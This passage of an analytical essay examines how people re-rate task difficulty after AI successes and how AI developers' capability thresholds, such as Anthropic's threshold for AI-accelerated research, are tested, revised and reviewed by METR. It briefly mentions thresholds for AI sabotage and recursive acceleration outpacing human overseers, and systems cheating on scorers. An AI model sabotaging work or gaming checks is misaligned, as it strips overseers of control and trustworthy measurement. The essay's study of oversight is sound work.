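Wu did report that some people on social media claimed the problems solved in their own fields were "actually not so important". This is second-hand and concerns importance rather than difficulty, but the AI effect predicts this reaction. Mathematicians chose whether to write to the blog, and those who were unimpressed may have been less likely to do so. The responses therefore show that some experts kept their ratings, but not what share did.

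The evidence for what these mathematicians believed before October is mostly their own memories. Wu remembered expecting such results to come about a year later. Fischhoff and Beyth's students tended to remember their predictions as more accurate than they had been, so a mathematician who remembers being astonished was probably at least that astonished. Memories of having expected a result are less reliable.

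Roman Sauer's response shows how a solution can change one's view of what came before it. Sauer's favourite technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He knew it better than almost anyone, yet he was stunned to find it, along with two recent papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as they could be. The hard part may have been seeing that the technique applied. That is easy to overlook once somebody has applied it, and the problems can then seem to have been easy because the technique was already in print. Fischhoff's students likewise thought a fact more relevant once they knew which outcome it fitted.

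### When a lower rating is justified

People are often right to change their minds after seeing an outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimate for the next draw should rise. It becomes 4/7, or 57%, if every mixture seemed equally likely at the start. A person who raises it to 90% has moved it in the right direction but too far.

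An AI system's success works similarly, except that it is evidence about both the task's difficulty and the system's ability. Suppose a task is equally likely to be easy (difficulty 1) or hard (difficulty 3), and a new system is equally likely to be weak (ability 1) or strong (ability 3), on the Rasch model's scale from the previous section. The weak system has a 50% chance of solving the easy task and a 12% chance of solving the hard one, while the strong system has chances of 88% and 50%. If the system succeeds, the probability that the task is hard should fall from 50% to 31%, and the probability that the system is strong should rise from 50% to 69%. A person who concludes only that the task must have been easy overlooks the evidence that the system is strong.

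That calculation is about difficulty for machines. A machine's success does not change how long the task was measured to take humans. If ten engineers took about four hours each, the measured human time is still about four hours after a machine does the task in ten minutes.

To justify lowering a rating, then, one needs a reason that somebody could have checked before the AI system ran, even if nobody did.

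| Reason for lowering the rating | How to check it without any AI result |
|---|---|
| The answer had leaked | Search public text for the answer and find out when it appeared |
| The scorer accepts wrong answers | Submit deliberately wrong answers |
| Someone had already published a solution | Search the literature or ask specialists |
| People need less time than the rating says | Time more people |
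| A machine did it, so it can't have been hard | No check is possible |

People usually look for these faults after a surprising success makes them suspicious. That is fine if they also check the tasks that AI failed. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks have leaked answers and 30 others have wrong official answers, which no system can match by solving the task correctly. A system passes 40 tasks, including the 5 leaked ones, so its raw score is 40%. Auditing only the successes removes the leaked tasks and leaves 35 out of 95, or 37%. Auditing everything also removes the 30 faulty tasks and leaves 35 out of 65, or 54%. Auditing only the successes therefore lowers the score, even though the system is better than the raw score suggested.

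The same rule applies to Epoch AI's decision to drop a hypergraph problem from its collection after a model solved it. Epoch AI had published its minimum standard beforehand, so anyone could have checked the problem against it. The removal is justified if the editors applied the standard just as strictly to the unsolved problems.

### What a machine's success can reveal

Some people defend lower ratings on the grounds that nobody knows what a task requires until a machine does it. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* compares AI to the dye that doctors inject to make a hidden structure visible. In its example, from a seminar on whether people can be friends with chatbots, a student who had made friends entirely through text realised that these friendships had always included an unspoken assumption that the two would meet if one of them was travelling nearby. Nobody had needed to mention this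 until there were AI companions that couldn't meet anyone.

To tell such discoveries from excuses, the essay borrows a test from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. A new criterion for intelligence, or a new account of why a task was easy, should predict something that nobody has observed yet. Astronomers made such a prediction when Uranus strayed from its expected path. They proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet had to be, and found Neptune there. Followers of Ptolemy, by contrast, kept adding circles to their model of the heavens to fit what they had already seen.

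Hofstadter's revised view of chess does well by this standard. If a machine can play chess superbly without general intelligence, it should also be possible to build machines that play other board games superbly and can do nothing else. AlphaGo did this for Go in 2016, when it beat one of the world's best players.

*Summits and Goalposts* presents the ARC-AGI benchmarks as another good case, because each version was built to test a stated idea of what AI lacks. The third version was based on the idea that AI systems would struggle to explore an unfamiliar game and work out its goal. The leading models did score below 1% at first, but that was a weak prediction, because anyone who builds a test can try current systems on it before release. A stronger prediction would have covered how long the weakness would last, or which practical jobs the same systems would fail at. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%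 within six months under the standard conditions, which suggests that the weakness was much less lasting than the first scores implied. The scores can be compared only because the games and the human baseline stayed the same.

Critics who think that AI has solved only minor mathematics problems could take the same kind of risk by publishing a list of major ones they expect it won't solve within five years. Wu noted with some relief that the Whitehead conjecture was still unsolved after the October release. Most such lists that week would probably have included the Riemann hypothesis, which was solved 45 days later.

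If AI proofs give people no insight, as De Toffoli and Duede argue, mathematicians should be unable to build on them. But Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by 19 October experts had unpacked OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and one called the implications "staggering". Alpöge's timeline of the work that led to the Riemann proof also begins with an OpenAI result from 6 October. The objection is stronger against the Riemann proof, which came without a readable explanation.

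### When people exaggerate the difficulty

People can also overrate a task after a machine has solved it. A company that announces a result has an interest in making the problem sound hard, which is easy if the problem has been open for a long time. But as the Erdős problems show, a problem may stay open because few people have tried it.

Proof length is also a poor measure of difficulty. Alpöge first said that he had not released a written version of the Riemann proof because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that three days later he called this figure a joke and gave the length as 60,000 pages, most of which he thought unnecessary. A difficulty rating based on page count would have fallen by about three-quarters. The length reflects how Claude and Alpöge found and wrote the proof,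 and a later proof may be far shorter.

Forecasters can make a similar mistake about the problems that remain. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, the probability on a prediction market that somebody would settle the P versus NP question before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. (The question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) A rise from 5% to 50% is a change from odds of 1 to 19 to even odds. For the proof alone to justify that change, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 would have to be 19 times as likely if P versus NP is going to be settled before 2028 as if it isn't.

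Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction but also thinks 5% was too low. If the right starting point was 20%, the news needed to be only four times as likely under a yes outcome as under a no outcome to justify the new price. Part of the jump may therefore have corrected an older mistake, though we can't tell how much from the price alone.

### One hundred tasks, rated in different ways

A worked example shows how much these habits can affect a forecast. It uses 100 tasks with fixed human times. Ten take a person one minute, ten take two, ten take four, and so on up to 512 minutes, or about eight and a half hours. In this simplified example, AI systems master the tasks in order of length. The best system solves 20 in the first year, 50 in the second and 80 in the third. The table shows what five observers would record.

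| What the observer records | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share solved of the original 100 tasks | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Share solved of the tasks still called hard when the year began | 20% | 38% | 60% |
| Share solved when harder tasks replace the solved ones each year | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Longest task solved, with fixed human times | 2 min | 16 min | 128 min |
| Longest task solved, with times cut to a quarter after each success | 30 sec | 4 min | 32 min |

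The first observer changes nothing and sees a steady gain of 30 points a year. The second relabels the solved tasks as easy at the end of each year. In the second year, 80 tasks still count as hard and the system solves 30 of them, which is 38%. In the third year, it solves 30 of the remaining 50, which is 60%. This observer still sees progress, but the yearly gains are smaller. If the second observer relabelled the solved tasks before calculating each year's score, every score would be zero.

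The third observer keeps the test at 100 tasks by replacing the solved ones with new tasks that take people longer than 512 minutes. The system solves 30 more of the original tasks in the second year and another 30 in the third, but none of the new ones. The longest task the system could do became eight times as long between the second and third years, yet progress seems to have stalled. The test's builders have turned their attention to what machines can't do, as Santoro and Monin's participants did, though nobody has called any task easy.

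The fourth observer records the length of the longest solved task in human minutes. This length grows eightfold each year, doubling every four months. Replacing solved tasks with longer ones helps on this scale, because the original set can't measure anything beyond 512 minutes. At the end of the third year, this observer expects systems to reach the 512-minute tasks in eight months, after two more doublings.

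The fifth observer cuts each task's time to a quarter after a system solves it, reasoning that it must have been easier than it looked. The doubling time is still four months, because every solved task shrinks by the same factor. But the 512-minute tasks keep their full rating until a system solves them, so they seem to be four doublings away instead of two, and the forecast is eight months too late. An observer who instead multiplied every solved task's time by four would think systems had already reached 512 minutes, eight months too early.

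An observer who kept the right doubling time could therefore still get the date wrong, because the solved and unsolved tasks are no longer rated on the same scale. The abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the general danger that people who see the past as unsurprising will often be surprised by the future.

A test must be replaced once systems have solved nearly everything on it. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares that the usual design, text-only questions that are easy to grade and that experts can answer within hours, is obsolete. It advises builders to give up at least one of those features or to set tasks that no human expert can do. Such tests will be more informative about the strongest systems but harder to link to the old ones, because a task that nobody has finished has no measured human time, and a task without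 a clear right answer can't simply be counted as a success or failure. Builders can at least run some of the same systems on both tests.

### METR's change of tasks in January 2026

METR did that when it revised its task set in January 2026, and the comparison shows that a trend can change even when nobody relabels a task as easy. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also updated 53 of the tasks it kept, giving 26 of those a new estimate of human time. Its reasons for the updates and removals were mostly confusing instructions, scoring errors and ways for a system to cheat. Someone could have found these faults without any AI results, so the changes pass the test for justified revision.

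METR then measured 14 of its 33 AI models again, so the old and new trends are based on sets of models that only mostly overlap. For the trend since the start of 2024, the doubling time of time horizons fell from 109 days to 89, which raises growth from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold. METR had also moved to new testing software, but found that this explained a relatively small share of the changes.

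The trend became steeper because the older models' horizons fell while the newer ones' rose. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, so the gap between them grew from four doublings to nearly six. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it says is natural when tasks are added without a rigid rule for choosing them. Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, so the choice of tasks can affect the measured horizons even if every human time is accurate.

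The new set gives a more precise estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, with the upper end of the confidence interval falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But the revision moved forecasts by months. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks, and a working month of 167 hours is about five doublings longer. AI systems would reach that horizon in May 2027 if the doubling time were 109 days, or in February 2027 if it were 89 days.

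Trends over longer periods changed less. The doubling time since the start of 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the figure since 2019 stayed at 196 days. The old and new estimates since 2019 share some data, because METR reused the old results for the three earliest models instead of testing them on the new tasks.

METR's confidence intervals for the two estimates since 2023 overlap, at 129–211 days and 107–161 days, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The intervals show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Since 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set were also in the old one, one would expect the two estimates to be closer together than the intervals suggest.

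Someone who predicted in December 2025 that the doubling time since 2024 would soon drop below 100 days would have been proved right in January without any AI system having improved. Forecasters who use the doubling time therefore need to say which version of the task set they mean, and METR can help by continuing to publish results for both versions.

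## Difficulty measures in dangerous-capability thresholds

METR's revision of its tasks moved some forecasts by a few months. In a safety framework, a shift of that size can determine whether a developer has to strengthen its safeguards before releasing a model. A capability threshold has three parts: a description of an ability that could lead to serious harm, tests used as a proxy for that ability, and the safeguards required once a model has it.

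Suppose the ability is helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical weapon. Developers can't test this directly, so they ask the model questions about laboratory work, much like those in the Virology Capabilities Test. A model that could guide a novice through the whole process should be able to answer them, so one that fails probably lacks the ability. But a model that passes may also lack it, because a real attempt also involves getting materials, handling them and recovering from mistakes.

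Anthropic used to tie safeguards to capability thresholds more tightly than it does now. Under an older version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and with stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally.

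### What the thresholds compare a model with

Some thresholds use a human standard, such as the work of a particular kind of specialist. Others compare the model with earlier tools or an earlier pace of progress. The rest depend on the evaluator's judgment at the time. The table sorts the main thresholds in Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

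| Developer and ability | What the model is compared with | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | One of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Human |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | "Significant" help to people with basic technical training | Judgement |
| Anthropic, sabotage by AI systems | Whether such sabotage is plausible | Judgement |
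| Anthropic, automated research | All its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Human |
| Anthropic, accelerated research | Twice the pace of progress without much AI help | Earlier pace |
| OpenAI, known biological or chemical threats | The tools available in 2021 | Earlier tools |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | A mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, relative to 2024 | Human |
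| OpenAI, hacking | Automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Judgement |
| Google DeepMind, automated AI research | Any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Human |
| Google DeepMind, accelerated AI research | "Historical rates" of progress, with no figure | Earlier pace, then judgement |
| Google DeepMind, weapons and hacking | Enough help to add harm on a severe scale | Judgement |

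Few of these thresholds fit a single category. Anthropic's standard for known weapons describes the people who receive the help in some detail but doesn't quantify "significantly", so two careful assessors could disagree about the same test results.

Comparing new models with earlier tools works only if the same earlier tools are used each time. For example, a threshold might cover any model that raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous project by 15 percentage points. If the chance is 5% with the tools of 2021 and each year's model adds five points, it rises to 10%, 15% and then 20%. Assessors who compare each model with the previous year's will never find that the threshold has been crossed, while those who compare with 2021 will find that it has in the third year. OpenAI avoids this problem by fixing its comparison at 2021. In a footnote to its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic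 similarly asks what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

### Hacking tasks graded by experience and by time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sets no thresholds for developers, but it grades hacking tasks by the experience a person would need, with levels that include apprentice and expert. An expert task typically calls for more than ten years of experience. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that models succeeded on apprentice-level tasks about 50% of the time, up from roughly 10% in early 2024, and that in 2025 it had tested the first model able to complete an expert-level task. It also measured tasks by how long an expert would take, and found that the length of tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months.

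The time a task takes a person and the experience it requires don't change when a model succeeds, but they can rank the same two tasks in opposite orders. A specialist might find a subtle flaw in ten minutes that an apprentice would never find, while a routine search through thousands of machines might take the apprentice a week. The search takes longer but requires less experience. Experience is the better measure for a threshold about replacing rare specialists, as in Anthropic's rule on novel weapons, while time is better for one about long, unsupervised attacks. However, experience levels have no common unit, so forecasters can't extend a trend from apprentice to expert as they can with hours.

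### When a model passes a test meant to rule danger out

Capability thresholds and the tests for them tend to change as models improve, as Anthropic's records since 2023 show. Its first policy included a threshold for autonomous abilities, which the company tested for with placeholder tasks meant to take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced those tasks with ones it considered a stronger test of the same standard. It also downgraded the threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing instead of stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the levels of autonomy it first considered didn't warrant stronger safeguards.

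That decision was about danger, not difficulty. A task can take an expert eight hours even if a model that completes it poses little risk. Even if the developer has sincerely revised its view of the risk, the practical effect is the same as relabelling the task as easy, because a model that reaches the old level no longer triggers anything.

In March 2025, Anthropic set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 that November, its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the automated tests in February 2026. Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job remotely, and none thought so. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required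 assessments "more subjective than we would like".

If all 16 survey answers are "no", up to 17% of the company's researchers could still disagree, by the same 95% bound used for expert panels. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure what employees believe about their employer's product. The standard employees apply could also rise as they get used to better models, and Anthropic would have no record of the change.

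METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone, but it also relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

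The policy no longer includes the entry-level threshold. Anthropic rewrote the whole document two weeks after its determination about Opus 4.6, and version 3.4 refers instead to replacing the entire research staff or doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic notes, however, that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder safeguards. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August, and the company rated the risk from automated research as "low" with noticeably less conviction than before.

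The developers' reasons for moving away from fixed tests merit serious consideration. In its October 2024 change log, Anthropic argues that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or be more cautious than the real level of concern warrants. Its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a rule requiring a sixfold safety margin between a model and the next threshold, because nobody could predict abilities precisely enough to set the margin.

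The early tests were poor stand-ins for real work. An exam can leave out most of what a job requires, and OpenAI's internal records suggest that agents finish real research far less reliably than benchmarks imply. A developer is therefore right that passing a test doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. But that was equally true before the test, when the developer could have published what it would do if the model passed. Without such a plan, people who want to release the model decide how much the result matters.

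### A 40-hour threshold and a 16-hour test

Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model's 50% time horizon reaches 40 expert hours, but the developer's tasks are reliable only up to 16 hours. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, as they do for many models on METR's tasks, a model's true horizon implies the following results on 20 tasks of 16 hours each.

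| True 50% horizon | Chance of success at 16 hours | Expected successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 55% | 11 |
| 40 hours | 69% | 14 |
| 80 hours | 80% | 16 |
| 160 hours | 88% | 18 |

The model solves 14 of the 20 tasks, which suggests a horizon of about 40 hours, the same as the threshold. But with so few tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from 48% to 85%, which corresponds to a horizon of between 15 and about 120 hours. The developer therefore cannot tell whether the model has crossed the threshold.

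Adding more 16-hour tasks would narrow the range, but the developer would still be assuming that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond 16 hours. The developer can't confirm that assumption with tasks of 16 hours or less.

The test would have worked well a year or two earlier. A model that solved only one of the 20 tasks would clearly be below the threshold, and the developer could release it in good conscience. The test fails to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold only once models are capable enough for the question to matter. METR's actual measurements reached that point in early 2026, when its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended well past 40 hours.

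A developer in this position has about five or six months before the horizon grows from 16 to 40 hours, if it doubles every 3.6 to 4.3 months. The developer could use those months to build and time longer tasks. It could also decide beforehand to treat the threshold as crossed whenever its tests can't rule that out. This would sometimes bring in safeguards too early. If the model's real horizon were 20 hours, they would arrive one doubling, or about four months, too soon. That would do little harm compared with a severe danger, although it would do more if the safeguards also blocked much useful work.

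Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent in July 2025. In each case the company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for biological weapons, but could not comfortably rule it out.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Developers and outsiders have examined Anthropic's threshold for AI research more closely than any other in 2026. It addresses the danger that AI systems will speed up the development of better AI systems until progress is too fast for the people responsible for keeping it safe.

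Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares this rate with the one it would expect without significant AI help and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

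Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold. A company would therefore need a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a single year.

This is far more than doubling what researchers get done. If computing power still grows threefold, better algorithms must provide the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar figure of 2.5 to 3. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms, so tripling the pace with the same computing power would take nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step and for ideas becoming harder to find, she guesses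 that the labour of Anthropic's researchers must have risen about tenfold, but stresses how uncertain this is.

In February 2026, Anthropic described the threshold as compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, which could mean either that AI doubled researchers' productivity or that it doubled the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace. The distinction mattered because, in November 2025, the median estimate among heavy users on its staff was that Opus 4.5 had doubled their own output. If the threshold had referred to productivity, the company would already have reached it by those estimates.

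Self-reports of this kind are a weak basis for such a decision. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds a later claim of a fourfold gain very unlikely, if it means AI is worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything. Anthropic had good reason to prefer measuring the pace of progress, but after the first wording was public, it also chose the reading that is harder to satisfy.

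The July revision also settled which pace a doubling is measured against. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year but would now improve by only 5 without AI help, because the easy discoveries are gone. If AI tools bring the pace back up to 10, they have doubled progress compared with what it would have been, but the overall pace is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since the slowdown might continue to cancel out the help from AI. Under the July wording, the pace would have to reach 20.

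### What METR found

METR spent eleven weeks assessing the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, along with a review of the research section of Anthropic's August risk report. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

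Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

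The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

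Outsiders could not have reached the 1.9 figure from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it. Readers can see METR's conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

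METR's other document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models that existed on 15 July. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and it considered a higher value plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was accurate but gave readers little idea how close the company was to 2.

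### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe the threshold to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of its filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. In the amended filing, Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

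After reading METR's report and the policy, Cotra went further, writing on 6 November that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

The published index alone doesn't settle the matter, because its central estimate of 1.9 is just below the line and its confidence interval extends well to either side, much like the 14 successes in the 40-hour example. Her reading is stronger given the rest of the wording, which requires only that Anthropic expect a doubling and that it be plausible that automation explains much of it. METR's overall judgement, based on more evidence than the index, was also around two.

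On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card statement concerns a single model and the investor statement concerns the direction of the company's research.

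Waiting for observations would have delayed the decision. If the pace of progress doubles overnight and the company measures it over the previous 12 months, the measured pace is 1.25 times the old one after three months, 1.5 times after six months, and 2 times only after a full year. Using an expectation avoids this delay, but outsiders can't check it without the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic had METR leave out its forecasts for future models.

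Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its plans at this level include ambitious security research, recording and analysing all critical AI development work, and deeper checks of its models' behaviour. Its only commitments to delay depend on competitors. For example, it must delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may also choose to pause in other circumstances.

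Anthropic did delay a release at the end of November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes the decision as a pause in general releases while safety measures catch up. This pause doesn't slow research inside the company, where the acceleration is taking place.

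### An old baseline and an index built from AI results

The baseline in Anthropic's definition works like a difficulty anchor because it is the pace of progress before AI contributed much, which later models can't change. But AECI, the measure of the current pace, is based on AI results and, like the Epoch index, has no unit defined independently of those results.

A claim that the rate of progress has doubled assumes that every point on the index represents the same amount of improvement. Suppose the index rose 10 points in a baseline year and 19 points in the latest one, a ratio of 1.9. If each recent point represents only 80% as much improvement as an older one, the true ratio is about 1.5, and the company is well short of the threshold. If each recent point represents 20% more, the true ratio is nearly 2.3, and a company with the same scores has passed it.

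Different measures of the same model can also disagree. Anthropic's August risk report covers an internal system called Model 2. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research without the broader skills that raise an AECI score. If so, AECI would understate the ability that the threshold concerns.

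The ratio also depends on the choice of baseline period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. If Anthropic's progress had followed the same pattern, a pace 1.9 times that of 2024–25 would be about 3.6 times the pace before April 2024. Anthropic's rule calls for the fastest sustained pace without much AI help, which points to the later period and the lower ratio. But if AI was already contributing significantly by 2025, part of that period doesn't belong in the baseline, and the ratio of 1.9 is too low.

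Human working time could provide a partial check. Anthropic could time outside engineers on a fixed set of research tasks, done without AI, and track which tasks its models complete each quarter. The unit would stay the same from one year to the next, though this would not measure the pace of progress across the whole company.

### Fixed thresholds and revisable ones

A fixed threshold is valuable because it binds people who will later have reasons to ignore it. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that developers should honour a threshold even when they think a crossing "should not count", since that is the purpose of a commitment. He expects a company to change the threshold if its model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would still let developers relax a rule on good evidence, because nobody would dare to make rules strict if they could never be loosened.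 But he wants the bar for doing so to be much higher when a decision is pending.

The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The writer acknowledges that many people had still come to see the policy as binding.

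The record supports both positions. A rigid rule would have forced Anthropic to add safeguards for early autonomous abilities that it later decided did not need them. Such mistakes waste effort and make the next threshold harder to defend. But Anthropic replaced its entry-level researcher threshold just when it was struggling to show that its models were below that threshold. Although the new thresholds may describe the real danger better, someone who reads only the current policy would not see how far models have advanced since 2025.

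Developers can avoid much of the conflict by treating the parts of a threshold separately. They can replace a test whose answers have leaked without changing the ability it is meant to measure. They can also change the safeguards and defend the change as a policy decision. The description of the ability needs the most protection, because rewriting it can mean that a model that had crossed the threshold no longer counts as having crossed it, even though every measurement stays the same.

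### Rules for changing a threshold

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences. Revisions are therefore visible, but Anthropic does not have to wait before making them or get an outsider's agreement. Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report if the Trust requests one, or if the report both covers models that cross the research threshold and omits information important to the assessment. These review requirements do not cover changes to the policy itself.

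A simple rule would be to judge every model under the wording in force when its training began. The developer could still improve the policy at any time, but the improvement would apply only to models it hadn't started training. A threshold about the pace of research applies to a company rather than a single model, so it could use the wording in force at the start of each reporting period.

The July revision shows why it matters when a change takes effect. The revision took effect on 8 July, and the August risk report describes the situation on 15 July, so Anthropic must already have had most of the relevant data when it settled the wording. The change does not appear to have altered the verdict, because it excluded a case in which overall progress stays level, and METR found that progress had sped up. Outsiders can say this only because METR saw the private data. Applying the revision from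 the next report onwards would have avoided the question of whether it affected the verdict.

Some faults in a test come to light only after a model has been tested, and a developer shouldn't have to keep using a broken test. The developer could report the verdict under both the old and the new wording, and ask an outside reviewer to check whether the fault was there before the result and whether the developer looked for similar faults in tests that the model failed. The reviewer would need to see the unredacted results and have no financial interest in the outcome, as Anthropic already requires of those who review its risk reports. Changes that make a threshold stricter could take effect at once, since a developer gains little by inventing reasons to restrict itself.

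The developer should also record in advance how it will respond to an inconclusive result, so that it has less to decide after seeing the score. For the 40-hour threshold, it could promise to apply the safeguards if the upper end of the confidence interval exceeds 40 hours, or to run a named set of longer tasks within two months.

Reviews of this kind take time but not many people. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. Checking a single change of wording should take much less work.
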